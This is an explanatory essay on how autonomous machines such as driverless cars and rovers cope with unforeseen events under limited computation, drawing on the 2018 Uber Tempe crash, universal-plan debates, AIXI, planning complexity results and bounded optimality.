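# How autonomous systems handle unanticipated events with limited computation

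## What an unanticipated event is, and why computation is limited

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without step-by-step human control. Driverless cars, drones, planetary rovers and hospital delivery robots are examples. Engineers design such a machine for situations they can describe or collect data about, but the world it operates in also contains others. An unanticipated event is an event or condition for which the designers prepared no specific response. The machine must still choose an action, even if that action is to stand still, using its onboard computer and the time available.

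A television picture from Japan in 2011 shows people handling an unanticipated event. Motorists meet a tsunami wave, make U-turns and drive away. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) uses the scene as its leading example and suggests several ways the drivers could have known what to do. Those at the front saw the water. Others may have heard a siren or a radio announcement, and some probably noticed neither wave nor warning and copied the cars that were turning. These are guesses from a screen capture, but they give a fair idea of what a driverless car would need: a sensor that registers the wave, an internal category for it (even one as crude as "danger"), and a link from that category to turning round, although the route leads straight on. The car would have to detect the wave, categorise it and turn round before the water arrives.

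### Basic vocabulary

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous machine as working in a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners produce raw readings, which software turns into observations, such as a car 40 metres ahead or a lane marking on the left. Each observation is partial and noisy, so the software combines many over time into a state, its current estimate of where the machine is and what surrounds it. Most systems also compute features from the observations, such as whether the car ahead is about to turn.

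A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the system can represent. A plan is a sequence of actions that the software computes for a particular situation, such as a path around a parked van. Planning requires a world model, which is a way to predict the results of the machine's actions. A policy takes a lot of computation to produce but little to use. Planning takes little computation until the machine needs a plan, when it may take a lot.

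Unlike self-driving cars on public roads, factory robots are mostly protected from unanticipated events. A welding robot corrects its own movements, but engineers arrange the whole production line so that nothing unexpected reaches it, and human supervisors step in when something does.

### Why some events will always be unanticipated

More thorough design would shrink the problem, but Marron and colleagues argue that it cannot remove it. They give five reasons:

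1. People will invent new objects after the system is in use, and its owners may not install the updates.
2. Developers leave out some unlikely events on purpose, to save time and money, and rely on something else (a helpful bystander, say) to deal with them.
3. A successful product ends up all over the world, including in places its developers did not know or consider.
4. Rich environments contain so many actors and variables that no testing or verification tool can analyse the exponentially many combinations.
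5. Attackers look for exactly the weaknesses that the developers did not prepare for.

These reasons are not equally strong. The argument about combinations is close to arithmetic, because thirty independent yes-or-no conditions already give more than a billion cases. Leaving out unlikely events is a choice, and a richer or more cautious company could leave out fewer of them. It could also refuse to sell its cars in countries it has not studied. But any one of the reasons is enough for the conclusion, and new inventions alone would probably suffice.

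Marron and colleagues also define an object, event or state as unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or has one but cannot match the thing to it at run time. Software that can record an object only as a member of a known class will then either misclassify an unexpected object or discard it.

One accident illustrates both halves of the definition. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then alternated between the two, then settled for a while on bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her tracking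 history. Without that history, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label persisted, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, although it had a class for pedestrians, so it failed to match what it detected to a concept it had. It also lacked a concept it needed, because its design made no provision for jaywalkers.

Uber's designers could have predicted this event. Their test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and any driver knows that people cross roads in the wrong place. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on communication networks, defines an unanticipated event more strictly, as one that nobody could have predicted "with any specificity" during design. The Tempe crossing would not qualify. For most purposes the looser definition seems more useful, because an event the designers missed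 leaves the machine in the same position whether or not they could have predicted it.

### Three ways to fall outside the design scope

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, start from the problem that an autonomous system can face an infinite range of situations, but the budget for developing and training it is finite. Designers therefore make assumptions about which situations it will face. For example, a team building a car for North America may reasonably train it only to drive on the right. Such assumptions limit what the system can sense, which actions it can take and which features it can compute. The situations they cover are the system's design scope. Wray and colleagues classify situations outside this scope by what the system lacks.

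In an out-of-distribution situation, the system's observations and features still fit, but their values lie outside the pattern of its past data. Wray and colleagues imagine a car that learned to drive on roads with speed limits mostly below 100 mph, and whose owner now asks it to go much faster. The software can represent the higher speed but has no trustworthy policy for driving at it.

Other events are outside the designed features, meaning that the sensors deliver the relevant data but the software has no suitable way to interpret it. For example, a camera-based lane-following system trained without images of snow may have to work on a snowy road. The camera image may well contain the information it needs, such as tyre tracks or the line of a verge, but no part of the program looks for it.

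The worst case is a situation outside observation, where the sensors cannot detect the difference that matters. A car near an active volcano may be unable to distinguish lava from rock, so it will consider the same manoeuvres around both. More computation on the same sensor readings does not help much, because the readings do not contain the missing information. The car may still get that information from another source. For example, any Japanese driver who could not see the wave could copy drivers who could.

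The field uses the term "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. Wray and colleagues first contrast out-of-distribution situations with those outside the design scope, then list them as one category of the latter. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term for almost any kind of novelty. The narrow, statistical sense is the better one to keep, because most research on learning agents has focused on it. Wray and colleagues find far less work on missing features and missing observations, so a good result on out-of-distribution data is little evidence of how a system will handle snow or lava.

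### Rare events that designers did foresee

A rare event can still be anticipated. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van may be a once-a-year event for a given car, but every designer of driverless cars has thought about it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call such events "known unknowns" because designers know in advance what form they will take, but not when or how often they will occur. In their model, the world is always in one of a set of modes, Σ, which includes modes such as "sensor working", "sensor failed" and "other car cutting in". A contingency is a jump from one mode to another at an unpredictable time. The planner can prepare for the jump because it has a list of the modes. An ordinary car's list would not include a tsunami on the coast road, so its planner could not prepare for one in this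 way.

Hodge and colleagues make a similar distinction with traffic signs. A European car can fail on a Chinese sign because the sign lies outside the conditions for which engineers built the car. It can fail in the same way on a rare European sign, which lies inside those conditions, because the sign detector may never learn a sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The European sign, though, has an obvious remedy, which is to collect more pictures of it.

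The line between anticipated and unanticipated events is not always sharp, because it depends on how general the system's prepared categories are. A designer who never thought of tsunamis may still have written a rule for "large thing approaching fast". Marron and colleagues rely on this when they recommend rules built on abstract concepts like danger. A system with broad categories encounters fewer events it cannot classify, but its responses are less specific.

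### Where the limits on computation come from

Lack of knowledge would matter less if a machine could stop and work everything out, but no real machine can. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) adopts the AI researcher Pei Wang's view of intelligence as adapting to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Even foreseen events strain a machine's computing resources. Zheng and colleagues call their planning problem intractable to solve exactly, partly because of the number of possible mode sequences. Three possible modes over twenty time steps make about 3.5 billion sequences.

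Time is the most obvious limit, and perception uses some of it before planning begins. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a detector's output can lag the world by up to twice its processing time. If the detector needs 0.3 seconds per image, its result is already 0.3 seconds old when it arrives and remains the newest available for another 0.3 seconds. In their tests on recorded driving, an interval of half a second between images lowered mean average precision, a standard detection score, by 14.8%. A car at 45 mph travels 10 metres in half a second.

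Onboard hardware also limits computation. NASA's *Rover Components* page lists a processor that runs at up to 200 megahertz and 256 megabytes of working memory for the Mars rover Perseverance, with a power source that supplied about 110 watts at launch. The rover stops frequently to photograph the path ahead and check it for hazards. It has time to do this because its top speed is 152 metres an hour and the rocks in its path don't move.

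Cars carry much faster computers but still cannot run the largest models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page describes the company's Alpamayo driving models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers use them to train compact models, which then run in the car. On a small drone, the parts of the software have to share one processor. According to Gammelli and colleagues, object detection typically runs about 30 times a second, planning 10 times, and updates to the three-dimensional map only twice. The planner may therefore be using a map half a second out of date.

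Sensor attention is scarce as well. Sakib, Hu and Abdelzaher (2025), in *CSRAP*, consider a device whose graphics processor is too slow to examine every camera frame in full. It inspects a whole frame only at intervals, for example one in ten, and in between checks only the regions around objects it has already found. To choose among these, it computes for each object an uncertainty

U = w × (t − t₀) / A

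where w combines the object's importance with how quickly its position becomes doubtful, t − t₀ is the time since the last inspection, and A is the detection accuracy at the image resolution used. The scheduler keeps the largest U as small as it can. On video from Waymo's cars this gave better accuracy and recall than earlier schedulers. But U exists only for tracked objects. Something entirely new has no U and attracts no attention until the next full frame, which is an awkward property for a machine that has to deal with surprises.

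Design effort, the remaining limit, differs somewhat from the others because engineers put it in before the event. A policy, a compact model distilled from a large one and a ready-made emergency manoeuvre all result from computation done in advance. They save time later, but only in situations that someone thought to prepare for.

### Noticing also costs resources

Detecting novelty itself takes computation, and the amount varies widely between methods. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports running times for monitors that check a car's forecasts of where other road users will go. The lightest ones track only the forecast error and take under 0.01 milliseconds per step. A deep ensemble, which runs several copies of the forecasting model and compares their outputs, takes more than 10 milliseconds and multiplies the model's size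 by the number of copies.

The lightweight monitors use little processor time, but they still need to accumulate evidence before raising an alarm. At matched false-alarm settings, the fastest took about 17.5 time steps to detect a change in conditions, and the slowest took 59. A more sensitive threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Until the alarm, the car relies on bad forecasts. In the same experiments, artificial shifts averaging half a metre in the observed paths raised the forecast error by 148%.

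The Tempe crash shows how such delays add up. Of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, 4.4 passed before the software recognised an emergency. It then suppressed braking for another second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this pause because it worried about false alarms. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The operator, who had been looking down, looked back at the road about one second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it.

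At 44 mph, the car needed about 28 metres to stop with the hardest braking Uber allowed its software, and it covered that distance in 1.4 seconds at that speed. So when the software detected the emergency, before the pause began, it was already too late to stop the car. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk.

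Uber's car had enough time in total, but spent nearly all of it working out what the object was. Dividing that time differently might have saved the pedestrian's life, although braking hard at every object the car is unsure about is also dangerous. Designers have a fixed budget to divide between preparing, noticing, thinking and acting, and they have to settle most of the division beforehand, without knowing which event will come or how much time it will allow.

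## The ideal of competence in every situation, and why it cannot be computed

If designers could build a machine that acts well in every possible situation, they would not have to ration preparation and thought. This ideal, universal competence, has two well-known formal versions. In one, designers work out and store a response to every situation in advance. In the other, the machine starts with almost no knowledge and learns to act in whatever world it is in.

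### A stored response for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, called the stored version a universal plan. Planning programs of the time usually started from one known situation and produced a sequence of actions leading to a goal. If anything disturbed the world partway through, the sequence no longer fitted. Schoppers gave the planner only the goal, so it had to prepare reactions for all the situations the robot might face. The standard example is a robot that stacks toy blocks while a baby knocks them over. With a universal plan, the robot looks at the current arrangement of the blocks and takes the action stored for it.

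Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, attacked the idea and defined a universal plan precisely as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions. The robot can carry out a primitive action immediately, so "stop and think" does not count. A universal plan is therefore a policy that covers every situation the robot can represent, but nothing the designers left out of that representation. Schoppers wrote only of reactions to "anticipated situations", so even a perfect universal plan would not help a car that cannot distinguish lava from rock.

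Ginsberg's objection is about size. If the robot describes its situation with n yes-or-no features, and every combination can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. For 30 features, a table of all 1.07 billion situations takes up about a gigabyte at one byte each, which fits on a phone. For 60 features, there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ situations, so the table takes up more than a billion gigabytes. A computer that worked out a million responses per second would need about 36,500 years to fill it in. Sixty features is not many for a car, since describing 20 nearby road users with three features each (moving or not, in the car's lane or not, pedestrian or not) already takes 60.

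### Why compression does not rescue most tables

Nobody would store such a table entry by entry if a short program or a small circuit could reproduce it. Ginsberg's argument covers this too. Take the simplest case, in which the robot only decides whether or not to act, so that each entry is a single bit. The number of different tables is then 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Now count the circuits. A logic gate with two inputs comes in 16 types, and each gate input, as well as the circuit's one output, can connect to any of the n sensors or g gates. So there are at most

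16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with g gates. Two different tables need two different circuits, so g must be large enough for this number to reach the number of tables. With 30 features that happens at about 20 million gates, and with 60 features at about 10 million billion. Ginsberg describes the growth as being of the order of 2ⁿ. The formula actually gives something closer to 2ⁿ divided by 2n, which hardly helps.

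Other kinds of compression have the same problem, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. A one-bit table for 30 features contains about a billion bits, and fewer than one in a million such tables can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Coarser actions do not help much either, because the table already records only yes-or-no decisions, which are as coarse as actions get.

This argument is sound for most tables, but in most tables the entry for one situation is unrelated to the entries for similar situations. It is much less clear that a robot would ever need such a table.

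### The reply that real domains have structure

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the counting argument applies to any function with many inputs. It would prove that vision is impossible, because an image has many pixels, and that companies cannot process their business records. Both tasks are feasible because the functions they compute are far from arbitrary.

Chapman supported this with a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of blocks it is shown. Ginsberg had given the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a hard case, with more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements to consider. Chapman ran Blockhead on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. Its central system is a circuit of 152 gates, connected to a visual system that keeps a few markers on the image.

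Blockhead first moves one marker to the bottom block of the stack it has to copy. It finds a block with the same letter and puts a second marker there. A third marker moves to the top of whatever is piled on that block, and Blockhead moves the pile to the table one block at a time. It then puts the wanted block in place, moves the first marker up by one block and repeats the routine until that marker is over empty space. Blockhead never registers the letters on the blocks in the way, because they make no difference, so it treats almost all of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements alike. The markers also give it a little memory, whereas a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense depends only on the current sensor readings.

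The count of 152 gates makes the result look a bit better than it is. It excludes the visual system, which took the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of finding them in an image. Chapman also wrote the routine knowing the task.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) identified the weak assumption in the count, that the features are independent. A world of N blocks has about N^N states, but actual universal plans for it grow only as N³. For ten blocks, there are about ten billion states, but the plan size is only about a thousand. The plans stay small because their rules use variables. One rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, move it away" replaces a separate rule for each block. In an earlier reply to Ginsberg, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described universal plans as a store of reactions to whole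 classes of situations, which uses memory to save time.

In Ginsberg's best answer, the baby keeps moving the first block. A person might then carry both blocks to the spot together, or might lock the baby in the bathroom. Whether locking the baby in the bathroom is wise depends partly on whose baby it is. Compact plans work because someone has decided which features to ignore, and an unanticipated event can make one of those features matter. Chapman largely accepts this, conceding that Pengi, a larger program with the same architecture as Blockhead, is "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations".

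The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg agreed that designers can plan for all reasonably likely contingencies, and even vaguely likely ones. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) then distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store answers for only some situations, and he believed the other side accepted this distinction. He objected to plans of the first kind.

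### A proof about small, fast plans

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, thought that neither side had settled the question formally, and proved a theorem about it. They considered universal plans that are small and fast, meaning that their size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and complete, meaning that they reach the goal from every situation from which it is reachable. They showed that some planning problems have no such plan unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, collapses to its second level. Most complexity theorists think that it does not, although nobody has proved this.

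For each number n, Jonsson and Bäckström's proof constructs a single planning domain whose starting situations encode all the logic puzzles of a standard type with n variables. The robot can reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A small, fast and complete universal plan would settle all of these puzzles within 8n³ + 2n actions, which would make it an implausibly good puzzle solver. The domain is also very simple, since no action ever undoes anything and each has at most two preconditions.

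The problem is easy if either memory or time is unlimited. With unlimited memory, designers can store an enormous decision tree that the robot searches quickly. With unlimited time, a compact planner can work out a shortest plan from scratch at every step and carry out only its first action. Either method achieves completeness, but a machine in traffic is short of both memory and time. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, repeated the result and turned to a randomised approach.

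Engineers have still kept the universal plan as an ideal. In *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1997) write that a planner would ideally build one. They then cite Ginsberg and settle for less than a universal plan in CIRCA, their control software for a simulated aircraft.

### The universal learning agent

Designers must know what each action does to write a universal plan. AIXI, an agent that the AI theorist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does not need this knowledge. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π gives an action for each history.

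Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same ingredients to define a measure of intelligence, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, set out as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Υ(π) is the score of policy π, and the sum Σ runs over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in environment ν, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. The weight is 1/1,024 if the shortest program is 10 bits long, and just under a millionth if it is 20 bits long.

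AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. It uses these weights as its prior, the probabilities it assigns before making any observations. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the others. It then calculates the expected reward of each available action across all the environments, assuming it acts optimally afterwards, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its designers don't have to anticipate tsunamis, because some of the environments in the sum contain them.

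AIXI cannot run on any computer, however large. To find the shortest program that generates an environment, a computer would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which. A computer can run the programs in parallel and improve its estimates as more of them finish, but it cannot calculate how far off those estimates are.

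Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl. It considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each of them t steps of computation per decision. A single search at the start keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. At each decision, AIXItl runs these programs and takes the action output by the one with the highest estimate. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. If l is 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters and shorter than any existing driving program, there are roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 40,000 years for one decision, even if every program took a single operation.

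### AIXI depends on its prior

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI might act badly even with unlimited computation, because the length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine). This choice matters little for pure prediction, where a different language adds at most a constant number of errors. But they proved that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent learns only about the actions it takes.

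The main example is the "dogmatic prior". It starts with any computable policy, such as always turning left, and adds an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent turns left but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. This environment gets a weight of ½, and the normal mixture of environments gets a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. As long as the agent turns left, the two make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to permanent zero reward if it ever turns right. On a scale that runs to 1, turning right is therefore worth at most 0.0099 to the agent, so it will keep turning left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

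It follows that any computable policy, however silly, is close to what AIXI would do under some prior. The intelligence score also depends on which language sets the weights. Changing the language can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

These priors are contrived. Another of Leike and Hutter's examples makes all actions look equally good over a fixed lifetime, but it needs a language whose shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, a choice they call unnatural. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action. An ordinary programming language would probably not produce such priors, but we can't be more certain because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural for this purpose.

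More exploration would help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. This is fine in a simulation, but a car that used it to find out whether the dark surface ahead is rock or lava could drive into lava.

### What the hardness theorems assume

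Other theorems suggest that more modest ideals are also unattainable. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a simple planning format in which a situation is a list of true-or-false conditions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the machine can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and no limit on time. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The proof translates the steps of any computer with limited memory into planning actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input.

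Most of Bylander's assumptions make planning easier. The starting situation is completely known, actions never fail, and a plan of any length is acceptable. The demanding assumption is that the planner must answer correctly in every case. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. If no action makes a condition false, a plan needs at most one step per condition, and the problem becomes NP-complete. That is easier, but most researchers believe it still takes exponential time in the worst case. Planning becomes tractable only under severe restrictions, for example if every action changes just one condition and never requires a condition to be false. A slightly modified blocks world meets that restriction, but hardly any practical domain does.

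Planning is harder still for a machine that cannot observe its full state and whose actions have uncertain effects. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that if the number of steps is also unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. But with a fixed number of steps, a computer can in principle check every plan. It can also ignore the distant future with little loss when later rewards count for less. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step, everything after step 1,000 makes up less than a twenty-thousandth of the possible total.

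The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready proved for optimisation in 1997, have a counterpart in learning. Averaged equally over all possible target functions, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on situations it has not seen. For example, three yes-or-no features make eight situations. Suppose a machine has learned the right yes-or-no response to five of them. There are eight ways to fill in the other three, and if all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing gets 1.5 of the three right on average, including guessing the opposite of what the pattern in the first five suggests.

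The theorem depends on the assumption that all environments are equally likely. If they were, the past would carry no information about the future, and humans could not learn to drive either. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, which gives simple environments more weight, but AIXI's performance then depends on the choice of weights, as the dogmatic prior shows.

### From the worst case to practice

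Worst-case hardness does not make planning impossible in practice, and the evidence mostly suggests that it is feasible. According to Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, most of the benchmark problems that researchers use are NP-complete or easier, and many planners do well on them. Worst-case results differ from practice partly because some of Bylander's hard cases have only extremely long solutions. With 60 conditions, the shortest plan could have up to about 10¹⁸ steps, which no robot could carry out even if it were given the plan.

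Settling for a good plan instead of the best one can also make planning much easier. Gupta and Nau (1992) showed in *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* that finding some plan in the blocks world is easy, while finding the shortest is NP-hard. A machine in an emergency usually needs any plan that works. Bylander also reports that most planning problems drawn at random under certain assumptions can be solved efficiently.

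However, this evidence is weaker for unanticipated events than for ordinary ones. Researchers chose the benchmarks, and an average-case result holds only for the distribution its author assumed. Nobody knows the distribution of events that designers failed to think of. Attackers will also look for the slow cases. A planner that nearly always takes a tenth of a second may need a minute for a strange situation, which may be longer than a car has to respond.

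The theorems allow for machines that handle most surprises well. But if the usual conjectures are true, no machine can guarantee an answer to every problem within tight limits on time and memory. This is one reason some researchers replaced the ideal with bounded optimality, which means being the best program that a given machine can run in a given class of environments.

### Is general competence always relative?

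Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and claims that the term "artificial general intelligence" has no meaning until one specifies the tasks. He writes it as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the agent, T a family of tasks, μ a probability distribution over those tasks, Π a way of scoring performance and B a budget of computation, memory, data, time and tool use. The agent must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching a threshold score on a task drawn from μ, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

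To prove that generality is relative, Majumdar picks one task on which an agent does well and one on which it does badly. The agent passes if the task distribution μ contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. This result is close to trivial, because he defines generality relative to μ from the start. He also proves that an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. But an agent that did well on every task in the family would pass under all distributions, so to exclude such an agent, Majumdar needs the extra premise that every agent fails at something.

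If the family contains every possible task, the premise is easy to defend. Majumdar notes that tasks can encode undecidable problems. The volcano example gives an even simpler argument. Two worlds could produce identical sensor readings, but with rock on the left-hand path and lava on the right in one, and the reverse in the other. No agent can do well in both, however much computing power it has, and one that chooses at random survives only half the time. Literal universal competence is therefore impossible, even for AIXI.

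For a limited family, such as motorway driving, theory alone cannot establish the premise, so one has to test the agent. A limited family could also be as wide as all paid work, and most people would consider an agent that did all of it well to be general, whatever μ was.

Several of Majumdar's stronger claims do not hold as stated. He writes that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy generality, but his proof requires a change larger than δ. If the standard tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent currently fails on 1%, the distribution has to shift by more than four percentage points. In his proof that universal robustness is impossible, he counts any chance of a worse result as a violation, which is correct only if the tolerated share of failures is zero.

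Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no computable procedure can correctly certify which agents are general. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide a non-trivial property of the behaviour of arbitrary programs from their code. But Majumdar's agents are not arbitrary programs, because they all keep within a budget. If the family of tasks is finite and each task has a time limit, an examiner can test the agent on all of them. This would take too long for a large family, but a random sample gives a good estimate. An agent that passes all 3,000 tasks drawn from the examiners' distribution μ has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.1% on tasks from μ. The estimate doesn't cover events that μ leaves out.

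## Competence within a context

Engineers who give up on universal competence usually judge a system by its context-bounded competence, which is its ability to act well within a stated range of situations and with stated computing resources. Makers of driverless cars, for example, specify the roads, speeds and weather in which they intend a car to drive, and judge it only under those conditions.

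The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality" for decisions made with limited time and ability to calculate. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, cite Simon's comparison of rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the computing ability of the agent. Both are needed to explain the behaviour.

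Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option found that reaches a preset "aspiration level". A car could accept the first path that stays a metre clear of everything, although a longer search might find a smoother one. This saves computation, but someone has to choose the level, and if it is too high, the car may not find an acceptable path in time to avoid a collision.

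### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned Simon's idea into a stricter standard, bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of all programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M. To calculate it, the designer scores what would happen in each environment and averages the scores, weighted by the probabilities. "Argmax" picks the program with the highest average.

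Suppose a delivery robot on a pavement has to get out of the way of cyclists. It scores 1 if it does and 0 if it moves too late or the wrong way. In 70% of encounters it has one second, and in the other 30% it has five. An exact planner always finds the right move but takes three seconds, so it averages 0.3. A crude rule, "move towards the larger gap", takes 0.2 seconds and works 80% of the time, so it averages 0.8. A program that runs the crude rule first, and then the exact planner if there is time, averages 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86.

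The ranking depends on both the computer and the environment. On a computer four times as fast, the exact planner needs 0.75 seconds and scores a perfect 1. On the original computer, it would also beat the crude rule on a quieter pavement where 90% of encounters allow five seconds.

The exact planner computes the best action, but it is not the best program because it can take too long. Russell and Subramanian call this calculative rationality, meaning that the program eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started computing. A chess program with calculative rationality picks the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Uber's software in Tempe similarly recognised the emergency too late.

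Having the program work out which computations are worth their time before each decision also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer optimises over whole programs in advance. It also sets a standard that at least one program is guaranteed to meet. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

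For simpler machines, Russell and Subramanian could find the best program and prove it was optimal. Their machine has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and average quality. If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program runs the procedure with the highest average quality among those that finish in time. If each second of thought instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the procedure that maximizes average quality minus c times running time. If the deadline is uncertain, it may be better to run several procedures in sequence, from quick and crude to slow and accurate, and act on the best result available when time runs out.

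They tried this on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored roughly 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's performance also hardly changed when the letters arrived at more irregular intervals, which is encouraging for machines whose time limits are unpredictable.

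### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster processor can change which program is best. It is also very hard to prove for anything more complicated than the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian therefore added a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

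for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀. Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V\* is the program's worst score among environments of complexity n. In other words, the program has no fault in complex environments that a fixed increase in speed would not cure. This is only useful if k is small. A program that needs a machine a billion times as fast also satisfies the definition.

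The looser standard allows one program to handle many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, then four, eight and so on. Suppose time runs out after t units. One deadline in this series is at least t but less than 2t, and running every procedure up to and including that one takes less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them before time runs out, and its answer is at least as good as that of a program built for the actual deadline.

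One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline can come at any moment in the first ten seconds. An optimal program for the original machine reaches quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds. On the faster machine, the universal program reaches 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds.

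A faster processor can therefore largely make up for a designer's ignorance of when an emergency will end, but not of what the emergency will be, because the construction requires the designer to already have good procedures for the task.

### What the designer's E leaves out

The main objection to bounded optimality is that the designer has to specify **E** and its probabilities, and **E** leaves out unanticipated events. An environment outside **E** adds nothing to V, so the best program for **E** may do anything there.

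The standard can even penalize caution. Suppose the pavement robot could run an extra routine to back away from anything it cannot classify. If every object in **E** has a class, the routine never improves the score. If the routine also takes a little time, it lowers the score, so the bounded-optimal program does not include it.

Israelsen and colleagues point out that designers are boundedly rational too, so some of their assumptions will fail. When one does, the machine is often far less likely to perform as designed.

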